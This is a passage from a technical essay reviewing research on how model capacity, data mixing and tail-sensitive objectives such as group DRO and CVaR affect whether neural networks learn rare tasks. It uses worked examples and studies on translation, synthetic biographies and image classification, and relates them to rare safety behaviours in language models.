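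rp > (1 − r) αA / M^(α+1)

When r is small, the right-hand side is a threshold frequency proportional to M^−(α+1). If another million bits of web knowledge would lower the loss by 0.001, each bit would lower it by a billionth, so only facts that come up more than once in a billion predictions are worth storing.

The researchers estimate α at 0.283 from the loss of models of different sizes on web text. Ten times the capacity should then lower the threshold by a factor of 10^1.283, or about 19, and learning facts ten times rarer should take about six times the capacity. Their experiments with made-up biographies gave an exponent of 1.152 instead of 1.283, so a tenfold increase in capacity would lower the threshold by a factor of about 14.

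If all the facts in a dataset are equally frequent, they cross the threshold together. Below the threshold, the best model learns none of them, even if it has ample capacity to store them all. Just above it, all additional capacity goes to the facts until the model has stored the whole set, and further capacity then goes to web text. According to the theory, a developer who finds no trace of the rare material in a small model can infer almost nothing about how well a larger model would learn it.

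The threshold also allows reweighting to be compared with increasing model size. If a fact has a nineteenth of the required frequency, a developer can either build a model with ten times the capacity or give the fact nineteen times the weight. Reweighting takes much less compute, but it leaves the model less capacity for other things, here the finer regularities of web text.

With S equally frequent facts, p is 1/S, so the mixing ratio needed to learn them is proportional to S. Discarding half the facts at random without changing the mixing ratio doubles the frequency of the rest, which could lift them over the threshold for being learned. Similarly, in a dataset of rare cases, a small model might learn less from a few examples each of a thousand kinds of emergency than from many examples each of a hundred kinds. This assumes that the kinds have nothing in common, which is rarely true of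 behaviour.

### Two tasks and four features

Both theories assume that training minimizes average loss. A small example shows what changes under other objectives. It has a common task with frequency 0.99 and a rare task with frequency 0.01. Each task has four features of its own, with importances 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the loss on a task is the total importance of its missing features. The model can store four whole features.

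Under ERM, the common features have utilities of 7.92, 3.96, 1.98 and 0.99, and the rare ones 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The least useful common feature is about twelve times as useful as the most useful rare one, so ERM keeps all four common features and none of the rare ones. The common task's loss is 0 and the rare task's is 15, but the average is only 0.15.

The other objectives can be applied to the same task losses. For example, when the rare task has the higher loss, CVaR over the worst 5% of cases covers the whole rare task (1% of cases) and another 4% from the common task, so it equals 0.2 times the rare loss plus 0.8 times the common loss. In the table, the lowest value in each column is in bold.

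| Features kept (common + rare) | Task losses (common, rare) | ERM | TERM, t = 0.1 | TERM, t = 1 | TERM, t = 2 | CVaR, worst 5% | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0 | 0, 15 | **0.15** | **0.34** | 10.39 | 12.70 | 3.0 | 15 |
| 3 + 1 | 1, 7 | 1.06 | 1.08 | **2.61** | 4.70 | **2.2** | 7 |
| 2 + 2 | 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | **3.00** | 3.0 | **3** |
| 1 + 3 | 7, 1 | 6.94 | 6.95 | 6.99 | 6.99 | 7.0 | 7 |

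A model trained with TERM keeps the same features under a slight tilt. It drops one common feature when t reaches about 0.23 and a second when t reaches about 1.12. With CVaR, the model drops the first when the tail shrinks below 9% of cases and the second when it shrinks below 3%.

With a moderately tail-sensitive objective, the model picks up the most valuable rare feature first, and this exchange adds the least average loss for each point it takes off the rare task's loss. In the first exchange, the model gives up a common feature worth 1 for a rare feature worth 8. The average loss rises by 0.91, or about 0.11 per point. In the second, it gives up a common feature worth 2 for a rare feature worth 4, and the average loss rises by 0.49 per point. A developer who is unsure how much to protect the rare task may therefore find that a mild tail-sensitive objective gets most of the benefit.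 In this example, it removes 8 of the 15 points of rare loss and raises the average loss by less than a third as much as group DRO, which removes 12.

A tail-sensitive objective can also protect the rare task too little. Suppose errors on the rare task are far more harmful than errors on the common one, and the developer minimizes the harm-weighted average. The first exchange lowers that average if the harm ratio exceeds about 12, and the second if it exceeds about 50. Above 198, a third exchange also lowers it, giving up a common feature worth 4 for a rare one worth 2. Group DRO never makes the third exchange, because doing so would leave the common task with the higher loss.

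Average-case training can produce every allocation in the table if the mix of data is changed. The model keeps one rare feature if developers raise the rare task's share of the data above 11%, and two if they raise it above 33%.

This equivalence depends on the first features of each task being the most valuable. It fails, for example, when two tasks each need two features to work. Suppose the loss on each task is 10 with neither feature, 9 with one and 0 with both. If the model can store only two features, any weighted average selects a model that does one task perfectly and fails the other. Group DRO selects one feature for each task, which gives a loss of 9 on both. No data mix produces that solution, but few developers would want it, since the model does both tasks badly. If a rare safety behaviour works only when all its parts are in place, a compromise like this could use up capacity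 without producing the behaviour.

### How the conflict fades as capacity grows

Changing only the number of features that the model can store gives these results:

| Features stored | Rare task's loss, ERM | Rare task's loss, group DRO | Average loss, ERM | Average loss, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 7 | 3.12 | 7.00 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 0.15 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

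With eight features the model stores everything, both losses are zero, and the choice of objective makes no difference. The choice matters only when capacity is scarce, because protecting the tail then raises the average loss, whichever objective is used.

The first two rows show how misleading the average can be during scaling. Under ERM, doubling the capacity from two features to four cuts the average loss by 95 percent but leaves the rare task's loss unchanged, because the common task still has features that rank above the rare task's. Under group DRO, the same doubling cuts the rare task's loss from 7 to 3.

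Increasing a model's size can therefore replace using a tail-sensitive objective, but only once the model has capacity left after learning the common tasks. Real language models are probably closer to that point for some behaviours than for others, depending on how much detail the model must store for each.

### When no allocation would be enough

In the example with four features, the model could do the rare task perfectly by storing nothing else. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, considers models that could not do so even then. Let a be a model's average loss, a_b its loss on a subgroup b, and a_b* the lowest loss on the subgroup that any model of the given type can reach. Let ε be the loss outside the subgroup divided by the loss inside it, so that ε = 1 means equal treatment and a small ε means that the subgroup does much worse. If a_b* is above zero, every model with ε ≤ 1 satisfies

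a ≥ ε a_b*

The proof starts from the average loss, which is p_b a_b + (1 − p_b) ε a_b, where p_b is the subgroup's share of the data. Since ε is at most 1 and a_b can't be lower than a_b*, the average is at least ε a_b*. (If ε is above 1, the bound has an extra factor of 1 − p_b.) If the losses are equal, ε is 1 and the average is at least a_b*. The average can be well below a_b* only if ε is small, which means the loss is much higher on the subgroup than on the rest of the data.

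With two features, the theorem applies to the example. The model's lowest possible loss on the rare task is 3, so equal losses imply an average of at least 3. The actual average is higher, because keeping one feature for each task leaves both with a loss of 7. With four features, a_b* is 0 and the theorem doesn't cover the model, yet ERM still leaves the rare task with a loss of 15, all of it due to competition for capacity.

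Than suggests that limits of this kind may explain why some disparities in language models would persist regardless of data scale or alignment method. That is possible, but a positive a_b* is weak evidence for it. No model predicts text perfectly, so a_b* is above zero for almost every subgroup of text, including those the model predicts as well as possible.

### Partial and shared features

The example makes the simplifying assumptions that the model stores each feature whole or not at all, that the two tasks share no features, and that training finds the best solution the objective allows.

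**Partial features.** In Huang and colleagues' model, the surviving fraction c of a feature can take any value between 0 and 1. ERM gains nothing from intermediate values, because its loss is linear in the capacity moved from one feature to another, so a minimum always lies at one end. TERM's loss is curved, so an intermediate value can be best. With t = 1 and partial storage allowed, the best solution keeps about 65% of the common task's third feature and gives the freed capacity to the rare task's second. This raises the common task's loss from 1 to 1.7 and lowers the rare task's from 7 to 5.6. For group DRO with room for five features, splitting the capacity for the fifth evenly between the tasks gives each a loss of 2, whereas the best whole-feature solution leaves one task with a loss of 3.

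Real networks may store features partially even under ERM. They can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains that a linear readout of a feature is perfect only if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and that any overlap adds noise. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) models a network that divides a fixed amount of clean neuron capacity among features whose importance follows a power law. The best division isolates the most important features well, with partial isolation extending into the tail. If this is right, rare features would often be faint instead of absent, and the cutoff would be blurrier than the ranking implies. A faint mania feature might be enough to recognize a textbook case but too noisy to identify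 an ambiguous one.

**Shared features.** Suppose the most important feature, worth 8, is the same in both tasks. Its total utility is the sum of its utilities in the two tasks, and ERM keeps it because it is useful in the common task. The rare task also benefits, with no additional capacity used.

| Features in common | Rare task's loss under ERM | Capacity needed for all objectives to reach zero loss |
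|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 |
| The most important one | 7 | 7 |
| The two most important | 3 | 6 |
| The three most important | 1 | 5 |
| All four | 0 | 4 |

Sharing also reduces how much the average loss rises when the worst loss is limited. With one shared feature and four stored, group DRO can hold the worst loss to 3 with an average loss of 1.02, compared with an average of 3.00 when the tasks share nothing. ERM's average loss with sharing is 0.07, so the difference in average loss between the two objectives falls from 2.85 to 0.95.

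This matters for language models because replying well to a user in distress draws mostly on abilities that ordinary conversation also requires, such as understanding the message and writing clearly. A model trained with ERM learns those abilities from ordinary conversation, but it neglects features that only the rare task needs, such as the difference between an excited user and a manic one. A rare behaviour can therefore look nearly complete in casual testing and still lack a feature it needs to be safe.

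Both theories describe the best solution a model of a given capacity can reach with unlimited data and training time. Actual training falls short, probably most on rare tasks, because updates from common tasks can undo what a small model has just learned from a rare one. The theories also leave out overfitting, which can waste the capacity that a model devotes to a rare task under a given objective.

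### How translation models divide their capacity

Researchers can directly measure how translation models divide their capacity. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) trained more than 200 models with roughly 20 million to 1 billion parameters, most of them on two language pairs at once. They had at least 600 million sentences for each pair and trained nearly to convergence, so that capacity was the main constraint. Each language pair had a weight p between 0 and 1 in the training mixture.

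The loss on pair i followed the law

Lᵢ(N, p) = βᵢ(p) / N^αᵢ + Lᵢ∞

where N is the number of parameters and Lᵢ∞ is the loss that remains at any size. Changing the weight altered only βᵢ. The exponent αᵢ and the remaining loss stayed the same, within the uncertainty of the fits.

From this law, Fernandes and colleagues derive an effective number of parameters for each pair. It is the size of a model that would reach the same loss if it trained on that pair alone. Setting βᵢ(p)/N^αᵢ equal to βᵢ(1)/N_eff^αᵢ gives

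N_eff / N = (βᵢ(1) / βᵢ(p))^(1/αᵢ)

N does not appear on the right, so each pair's effective share of the model's parameters depends on its weight in the objective, not on the model's size. For translation out of English, the model did about as well on a pair with weight p as a separate model with pN parameters, so the two languages mostly divided the model between them.

Tasks with small weights did better than that. In models translating from English into German and Chinese, German with a weight of 5% had an effective capacity of over 15% of the parameters, more than three times its weight. For translation into English, the factor was more than six. Sharing between tasks is the obvious explanation, particularly into English, where every pair has to produce the same language, but the utility ranking predicts some advantage even without sharing. If the importance of a task's jth feature falls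 as 1/j², a task with 5% of the data gets about 19% of the features, because its first few features outrank the larger task's later ones. This may be close to the measured figure for German only by coincidence, because the translation experiments don't establish that rate of decline.

A model divides its capacity smoothly among languages but gives none to a dataset of facts below a threshold, because returns diminish faster for languages. The first features of a language are extremely useful for predicting it, so the model learns some of them even for a language with little weight. In a list of equally frequent facts, every bit has the same low value, so the model learns none of them below the threshold. A rare safety behaviour probably resembles a language in its broad outlines and a list of facts in its details. If so, a limited model trained on average loss would learn the outlines even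 at a fairly low frequency but miss most of the details.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025), a later and larger study, estimates a greater benefit from sharing. It is based on 774 training experiments with language models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. In its fitted law, the capacity-related part of each language's loss grows with the number of languages K as K^0.11, so quadrupling the languages at a fixed model size raises that part of the loss by 16%. To quadruple the languages without raising any language's loss, a developer would need an estimated 2.74 times as much data in total, which is 32% less per language, and a model 1.4 times as large. If languages shared nothing, the model would have to be four times as large.

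The two studies differ on whether similarity between languages matters. Fernandes and colleagues found no significant difference between pairing German with French and pairing it with Chinese. Longpre and colleagues estimated transfer between 38 languages and found that a common script or language family clearly helped. Their result is more convincing on this point, since Fernandes and colleagues compared only three languages, all with abundant data. Their findings are also more worrying for rare material, because they report that low-resource languages such as Urdu and Pashto interfered significantly with every other language in the comparison. The tasks that most need features learned from other tasks may therefore have the fewest available.

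Neither law extends safely to very rare behaviours. The smallest nonzero weight that Fernandes and colleagues tested was 5%, which is five hundred times the share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania. Longpre and colleagues sampled languages evenly when they fitted their law.

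## Experiments that vary model size

Other researchers have tested rarer material than the translation studies did by training models of several sizes on the same data, always with the ordinary average loss. Because the data and objective stay the same, a consistent difference in what the models learn must come from the models themselves.

### Made-up biographies in web text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models only on synthetic facts, mostly biographies of invented people. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored around 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, whatever their size. With 100 exposures, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from a different measurement, on random strings.

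They then added seven tokens of junk text for every useful token. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, models stored a twentieth as much about them as models trained without junk. After 1,000 exposures, the gap had shrunk to a factor of 1.3. This suggests that a model learns most rare facts if it sees them often enough.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* reports a much harsher result with real web text. The researchers mixed 320,000 invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens. A fact counted as learned only if the model completed a sentence with the exact date, city, university, major or employer. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

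| Biographies' share of training data | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7% | 28% | 40% | 58% |

Random guessing scores 0.4%, so the models trained with a 10% or 20% share had learned essentially nothing. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose more abruptly, from near zero at every share up to 30% to about 80% at 40%. When the researchers fixed the share and varied the size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, accuracy again stayed near zero up to some size and then rose quickly above 60%. This rise occurred at a smaller model size when the share was larger.

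The 70-million-parameter model did have room for the biographies. Each contains about 46 bits of information (15 for the birth date and 31 for the other four facts), so the whole set takes about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store 140 million. The knapsack theory predicts this below the threshold.

More training didn't help either. At a share of 20%, accuracy remained near zero even after the researchers extended the 70-million-parameter run sixteenfold, to 512 billion tokens, with each biography appearing about 3,000 times. In other runs, the number of steps the model needed to reach a given accuracy rose in proportion to 1/r as the share r fell from 80% to 40%, and much faster below that. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as a power law fitted to the larger shares predicted.

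A developer who tries to improve a rare behaviour by reweighting could therefore wrongly conclude that reweighting doesn't work. Raising the biographies' share from 10% to 25% would have produced almost no improvement, although a share of 40% would have shown that reweighting can work.

To measure the threshold frequency, the researchers divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies and together made up 1% of the training data. For each model size, they identified the most frequent group on which accuracy fell below 80%. The threshold frequency varied inversely with model size raised to the power 1.152, in good agreement with the theory's predicted exponent of 1.283.

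The same pattern appeared for simple procedures. On the task of finding the largest of 30 numbers, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 3,500 of the 10⁶⁰ possible lists, so it must have learned a method instead of memorizing answers. However, models did not learn the method when the task's share of the training data or the model's size was below a threshold. Thresholds therefore apply to at least some skills, although both procedures the researchers tested were narrow and uniform in format. They expect transitions to be less visible in real datasets, whose items differ in difficulty.

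The evidence from larger models is weaker. The researchers found similar jumps at 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but trained these models on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest could have stored its entire training text. Its threshold probably reflects how quickly it learned, so it is weak evidence about competition for space.

### How common examples overwrite rare ones

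In the long run at a 20% share, each biography came round about once every 150 training steps. Huang and colleagues offer an account of what happens between such encounters. In their linear network, the gradient from the common tasks is limited by those tasks' residual, meaning the part of them that the network has not yet captured. The account has five steps:

1. A wide network has room for nearly all the features that the common tasks need. Their residual becomes small, and so do the updates that they cause.
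2. A narrow network runs out of room first. The residual stays large, and common examples can keep pushing hard on the shared parameters.
3. A rare example arrives and moves the parameters a little toward a feature that it needs.
4. Batches of common examples follow. In the narrow network they push the parameters back, while in the wide one they leave most of the change in place.
5. At the next rare example, the wide network builds on what it kept, and the narrow network starts almost from nothing.

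The smallest case has one neuron and two tasks that require it to point in different directions. Suppose the neuron points in the common task's direction, and a rare example turns it by a small angle. Each common update then multiplies that angle by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size, so after G common updates about e^(−2ηG) of it remains. With η = 0.001, 82% of the angle remains after 100 common updates and 14% after 1,000. In a simulation where the rare task made up a tenth of the data, a single neuron settled on the common task, whereas two neurons each specialized in a different task.

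This account predicts that spacing matters even if the total number of rare examples stays the same. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task from their synthetic mixture for up to 1,280 steps, then put all the missing examples into one batch. Networks of every width ended up with less of the rare task as the gaps grew, and narrow networks lost far more than wide ones. They also trained networks on the ordinary mixture for a million steps, ten times the usual number. Narrow networks were still no better at the tasks they had not fitted by the usual stopping point.

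### Rare tasks in language-model pretraining

The same researchers then trained versions of OLMo, a language model with public code and training data. These versions had 4 million to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to 210 billion tokens, with injected tasks that ordinary text could not have taught. For one task, the researchers assigned the numbers 0 to 99 to a hundred random tokens. Each example consisted of two of these tokens and a third that indicated whether the first had the lower number. The other task was addition modulo 100, with numbers again represented by random tokens. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so the researchers could test whether a model had worked out the hidden order or only memorized examples.

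The frequencies ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one in every ten batches. At the lowest, roughly one training sequence in ten thousand contained an example, the same proportion as users in distress in the chatbot's data. (The example took up only three tokens of the sequence, so it was much rarer as a share of tokens.)

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. To test whether they just learned faster, Huang and colleagues compared models at points where they predicted ordinary text equally well. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes then had about the same loss on the injected task, so size only made learning faster. With one example per batch, the smaller models' task losses levelled off one after another, while the larger models' losses kept falling. This plateau would be expected if the smaller models lacked capacity,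 though a finite run can't prove that they would never learn the task.

They also repeated the spacing test, injecting N examples every N batches, with N from 1 to 100. Loss on the task was higher when the gaps were long, but short gaps barely affected it. All these runs had the same average-loss objective and mix of data, so the difference comes from the order of training and can't be explained by a theory about which solution minimizes the loss.

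A tail-sensitive objective would only partly address this. It can make the update from a rare example larger, but batches that contain no rare examples still overwrite that update. Spreading rare examples evenly through training is an easy precaution under any objective.

Huang and colleagues also tried to observe interference in the gradients. They selected the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task and computed the direction in which the task as a whole would push them. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the gradient from ordinary text (0 means perpendicular). The similarity was 0.0001 ± 0.02 in the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million. At the steps with injected examples, the similarity between the task direction and the gradient of the whole batch was 0.08 in the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.04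 in a model with 300 million.

These numbers support the account less directly than the spacing tests do. A positive similarity means that ordinary text was, if anything, pushing the small model's neurons slightly toward the task. This looks like erratic disturbance rather than the steady push away from the task that the one-neuron example predicts. Part of the contrast is geometric, since random directions come closer to perpendicular as the number of parameters grows, but this effect may be one way extra width protects rare tasks.

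### When a network learns the minority late

Models sometimes learn a neglected class later in training. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. They cut one class to 50 images, about 0.1% of the total, and recorded when the network reached 90% accuracy on the training images overall and when it reached 90% on the small class. If the first took 10 passes through the data and the second took 55, the small class needed 450% more passes.

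That was the figure for the smallest network, with 543,000 parameters. Four networks with between 727,000 and 20 million parameters had delays of 270% to 292%, and two with 25 million and 42 million had delays of 157% and 145%. Bigger networks generally had shorter delays, but there was no clear improvement between 727,000 and 20 million parameters, and the networks also differed in design. The measure is also relative, so a network that is slow to learn the common classes can look better on it.

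All seven networks eventually classified at least 99% of the small class's 50 training images correctly. They all had the capacity to fit those images, although that doesn't guarantee that they would recognize new ones. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the smaller networks were undertrained.

Bachoc and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the loss. Over most of the parameter space, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss, so training first moves toward a solution that fits the majority. The minority noticeably affects the direction of training only near that solution, where the gradient is already tiny. In one experiment, they trained a network on the majority alone and then continued with all the data, about 3% of which came from the minority. The parameters had to move by only 0.6% of their overall length, but this took 469 passes through the data.

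If a developer stops training when average accuracy looks good, the network would fail to learn the minority even if it had the capacity to do so. The problem may be worse for language models, because they often see most of their web text no more than once. A classifier would eventually learn the minority with more training, but a language model's training could end before it does. An objective that gives the minority more weight would strengthen its gradient, and in this case could help without taking capacity from anything else.

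### Hard classes with plenty of examples

In the experiments described so far, models neglect examples because they are rare. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, removed this cause by using CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs with exactly 500 training images in each of its 100 classes. They trained 90 networks, with five random starts at each of 18 sizes from 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters. The table compares the smallest and largest of their plain convolutional networks.

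| Parameters | All classes | Five easiest classes | Five hardest classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 41.7% | 78.3% | 10.2% |
| 4.7 million | 75.3% | 94.0% | 52.6% |

The small network was far worse on some classes than on others, although every class had the same weight in the average. The hardest tended to be classes that look alike, such as boys and girls, maples and oaks, or leopards and tigers. The utility ranking implies this, since telling a maple from an oak takes fine detail and each detail lowers the loss only slightly. Alnemari and colleagues warn that small models will fail first on rare classes, such as unusual medical conditions. Their data support the related claim that small models fail first on difficult classes. A safety behaviour that requires a subtle distinction could therefore suffer even if it is common in the training data.

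They also argue that shrinking a network changes which images it gets wrong. Of the images that the smallest or largest plain network misclassified, only 35% were misclassified by both. The overlap is low mostly because the small network makes more than twice as many errors. Added size mostly removed errors and created few new ones. Their figures imply that the small network also misclassified about 87% of the images the large one got wrong, and that only about 3% of all test images were right in the small network and wrong in the large one. By comparison, when two copies of the smallest network were trained from different random starts, the images that one copy got wrong and the other got right made up about 10% of the test set in each direction.

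Parameter count is an imperfect measure of capacity here. A second family, based on a design for mobile phones, levelled off at 70% accuracy with 19.8 million parameters, while a plain network with a quarter as many parameters was more accurate. The largest plain networks had also nearly memorized their training images, so their remaining errors are probably due more to limited data than to limited capacity.

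### Capacity goes to structure that a model can use

Besides rarity and the number of examples, the other material in the training data can affect what a model learns. Howe and Wingate (2026) tested this in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* with a model of 14.7 million parameters. Half of its training data was English, and the other half was Russian, random tokens, or more English encoded in a separate vocabulary so that the model could not recognize the words as the same. Progress on the English half stalled, compared with a model trained on English alone, when the other half was Russian or re-encoded English. Random tokens did not make the model learn English less efficiently.

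The competing data had the same frequency in every case, but only data with learnable structure took up capacity. This agrees with the utility ranking, since noise has almost no features worth learning. It may also explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's junk mostly delayed the learning of facts, while web text prevented it, since web text always contains another regularity to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li also put a special token in front of every useful passage. The damage from junk then fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, apparently because the token identified the text worth storing.

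The noise is also an example of high losses that training cannot lower, because uniformly random tokens from a vocabulary of 16,384 have an expected loss of at least 9.7. CVaR or a strong positive tilt would give these tokens most of the weight, whereas the model trained on the average loss used little capacity on them.

Howe and Wingate also trained models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people, written as biographies, as questions and answers, or as both. A model trained only on biographies could complete 83.8% of the facts in a biography. When the training data included both formats, this fell to 18.8%, although the model answered nearly 100% of the direct questions. Giving each format its own vocabulary raised biography recall to 51.5%, but it also added parameters, because each vocabulary needs its own. Howe and Wingate conclude that the less ambiguous format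 took up more of the model's capacity. A developer who tested the model trained on both formats only with direct questions would have missed its poor recall in biographies. Similarly, a safety behaviour that looks reliable in a standard test format could be weak when the same situation arises in the middle of a story or a long conversation.

The study casts doubt on a reassuring idea in the theory, that a model can reuse features from common tasks for rare ones. Howe and Wingate encoded the same English text in up to eight separate vocabularies. In principle, a model could learn the language once and use it for all eight, but a model with 41.9 million parameters needed five times as many steps to reach a given loss with eight vocabularies as with one. The slowdown disappeared when the researchers gave the copies of each word identical starting values, so a shared solution existed that ordinary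 training had failed to find.

This is a deliberately extreme case, since real languages share names, numbers and loanwords. The researchers also ran most of their experiments only once, but the effect persisted in a model with about a billion parameters. If something similar happens with natural data, a model that learns to recognize mania in English might improve less than one would hope at recognizing it in Pashto.

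### How far the findings extend to deployed models

Released models provide some evidence of a size-dependent threshold. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* also tests the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on questions about facts from Wikidata, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often each fact appears in training data. For each model, the researchers found the popularity above which it answered 60% of questions correctly. Within each family, that threshold generally fell as a power of model size, and a line fitted to 30 models also predicted the OLMo models well. This is consistent with the frequency cutoff that Li proposes.

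The relationship is loose, however. When the researchers used it in reverse to estimate GPT-4's size from the facts it knew, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters. A developer could not use such a line to tell whether a particular rare item would be above or below a given model's threshold.

The controlled experiments also used models much smaller than today's largest. Huang and colleagues went up to 4 billion parameters, and note that they did not test larger models, much longer training, or extreme task frequencies. If the exponent of 1.152 held from 4 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion, the threshold frequency would fall by a factor of about 1,000. A large model could then learn many behaviours that a small one neglects, but the smaller models that companies deploy to save money would still miss them.

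None of these studies trained a model on a safety behaviour. Their tasks have short answers that are either right or wrong, whereas a reply to a user in crisis can be partly good, so sharp thresholds may apply only to the specific knowledge the reply needs. Every run also minimized the average loss, so the experiments don't show whether a tail-sensitive objective would have led the 70-million-parameter model to learn the biographies, or would have put the extra weight on unpredictable words in the web text.

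## Experiments on subpopulations in classification

Image and text classifiers allow the comparison that those experiments lack, between copies of the same network trained on the same data under different objectives. Most studies that make this comparison use datasets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the dataset's makers pasted most waterbirds onto water backgrounds and most landbirds onto land. In CelebA's blond-hair task, 94% of the blond celebrities are women. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Three quarters of the sentence pairs with words like "never" are contradictions.

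A classifier can score well on average by following the clue, so researchers divide the data into groups by label and clue (four groups, or six for MultiNLI) and report the accuracy on the worst group. The smallest group in each dataset is around 1% of the examples: 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images, 1,387 blond men among 162,770, and 1,521 sentence pairs among 206,175.

### Group DRO before and after regularization

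Sagawa and colleagues (2019) compared ERM with group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. They used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, both pretrained on other data. They first trained with the usual settings until the networks fitted the data, then tried two kinds of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. One was a penalty on large parameters, 1,000 times stronger than usual for CelebA and 10,000 times stronger for Waterbirds. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

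| Dataset and training | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, usual settings | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
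| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds but nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI. This is because the networks interpolated the training data. Under both objectives, they classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly, with training losses close to zero. If every loss is zero, so is any weighted combination of the losses, including the average and the worst group's loss, and reweighting has no effect. The CelebA network fitted almost all the blond men in its training data but misclassified most new ones.

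A regularized network can no longer fit every training image, so improving its fit to one group can again worsen its fit to another. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the ERM network classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty also brought test accuracy closer to training accuracy, so group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. For the group DRO network, the gap between training and test accuracy was still 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 in the largest.

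Regularization alone reduced accuracy on the minority. Under ERM, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping, while average accuracy declined only slightly and stayed above 93%.

These results involve two different failures, which a developer can tell apart by checking how the model does on the rare examples in its training set. If it does badly on them, it has neglected them, perhaps because it lacks capacity, and giving them more weight may help. If it does well on them but badly on new cases, it has memorized them. More weight then does little, but regularization or more varied examples can help. Language-model pretraining is normally closer to the first failure, because the losses never get near zero. Fine-tuning a large model for many passes over a few hundred safety examples could easily produce the second.

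### Why the weights can stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, turn the interpolation argument into a theorem. It covers any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and minimizes the weighted loss, which includes group DRO and most other forms of DRO. The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error:

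1. Each training step moves the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The weights change how much of each input goes into the sum, but no other direction is available.
2. The total movement since the start is therefore also a combination of the inputs.
3. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every example. Any weighting that drives the training loss to zero must end there.

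For example, suppose a model has three parameters that start at zero, and is trained on two examples. The first has input (1, 0, 1) and target 1, and the second has input (0, 1, 1) and target 0. Training ends at the parameters (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) whether the second example has 1% of the weight or 99%. The weights affect only how quickly the model fits each example.

For classification with the usual logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. That direction doesn't depend on the weights on the examples either, provided that none of them shrinks to zero. Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-error result to very wide neural networks. They also show that if the average training loss still falls below some small ε under regularization,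 the predictions differ from those of plain ERM by on the order of √ε. To change the predictions substantially, regularization has to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, as it did for Sagawa and colleagues.

The theorem assumes linear or extremely wide models and unlimited training time. Real networks can behave differently, as the 17-point gain on Waterbirds shows. In the theorem, the final model depends on the examples and the starting point, so Zhai and colleagues recommend more data, better pretraining, or loss functions that enforce wider margins for small groups.

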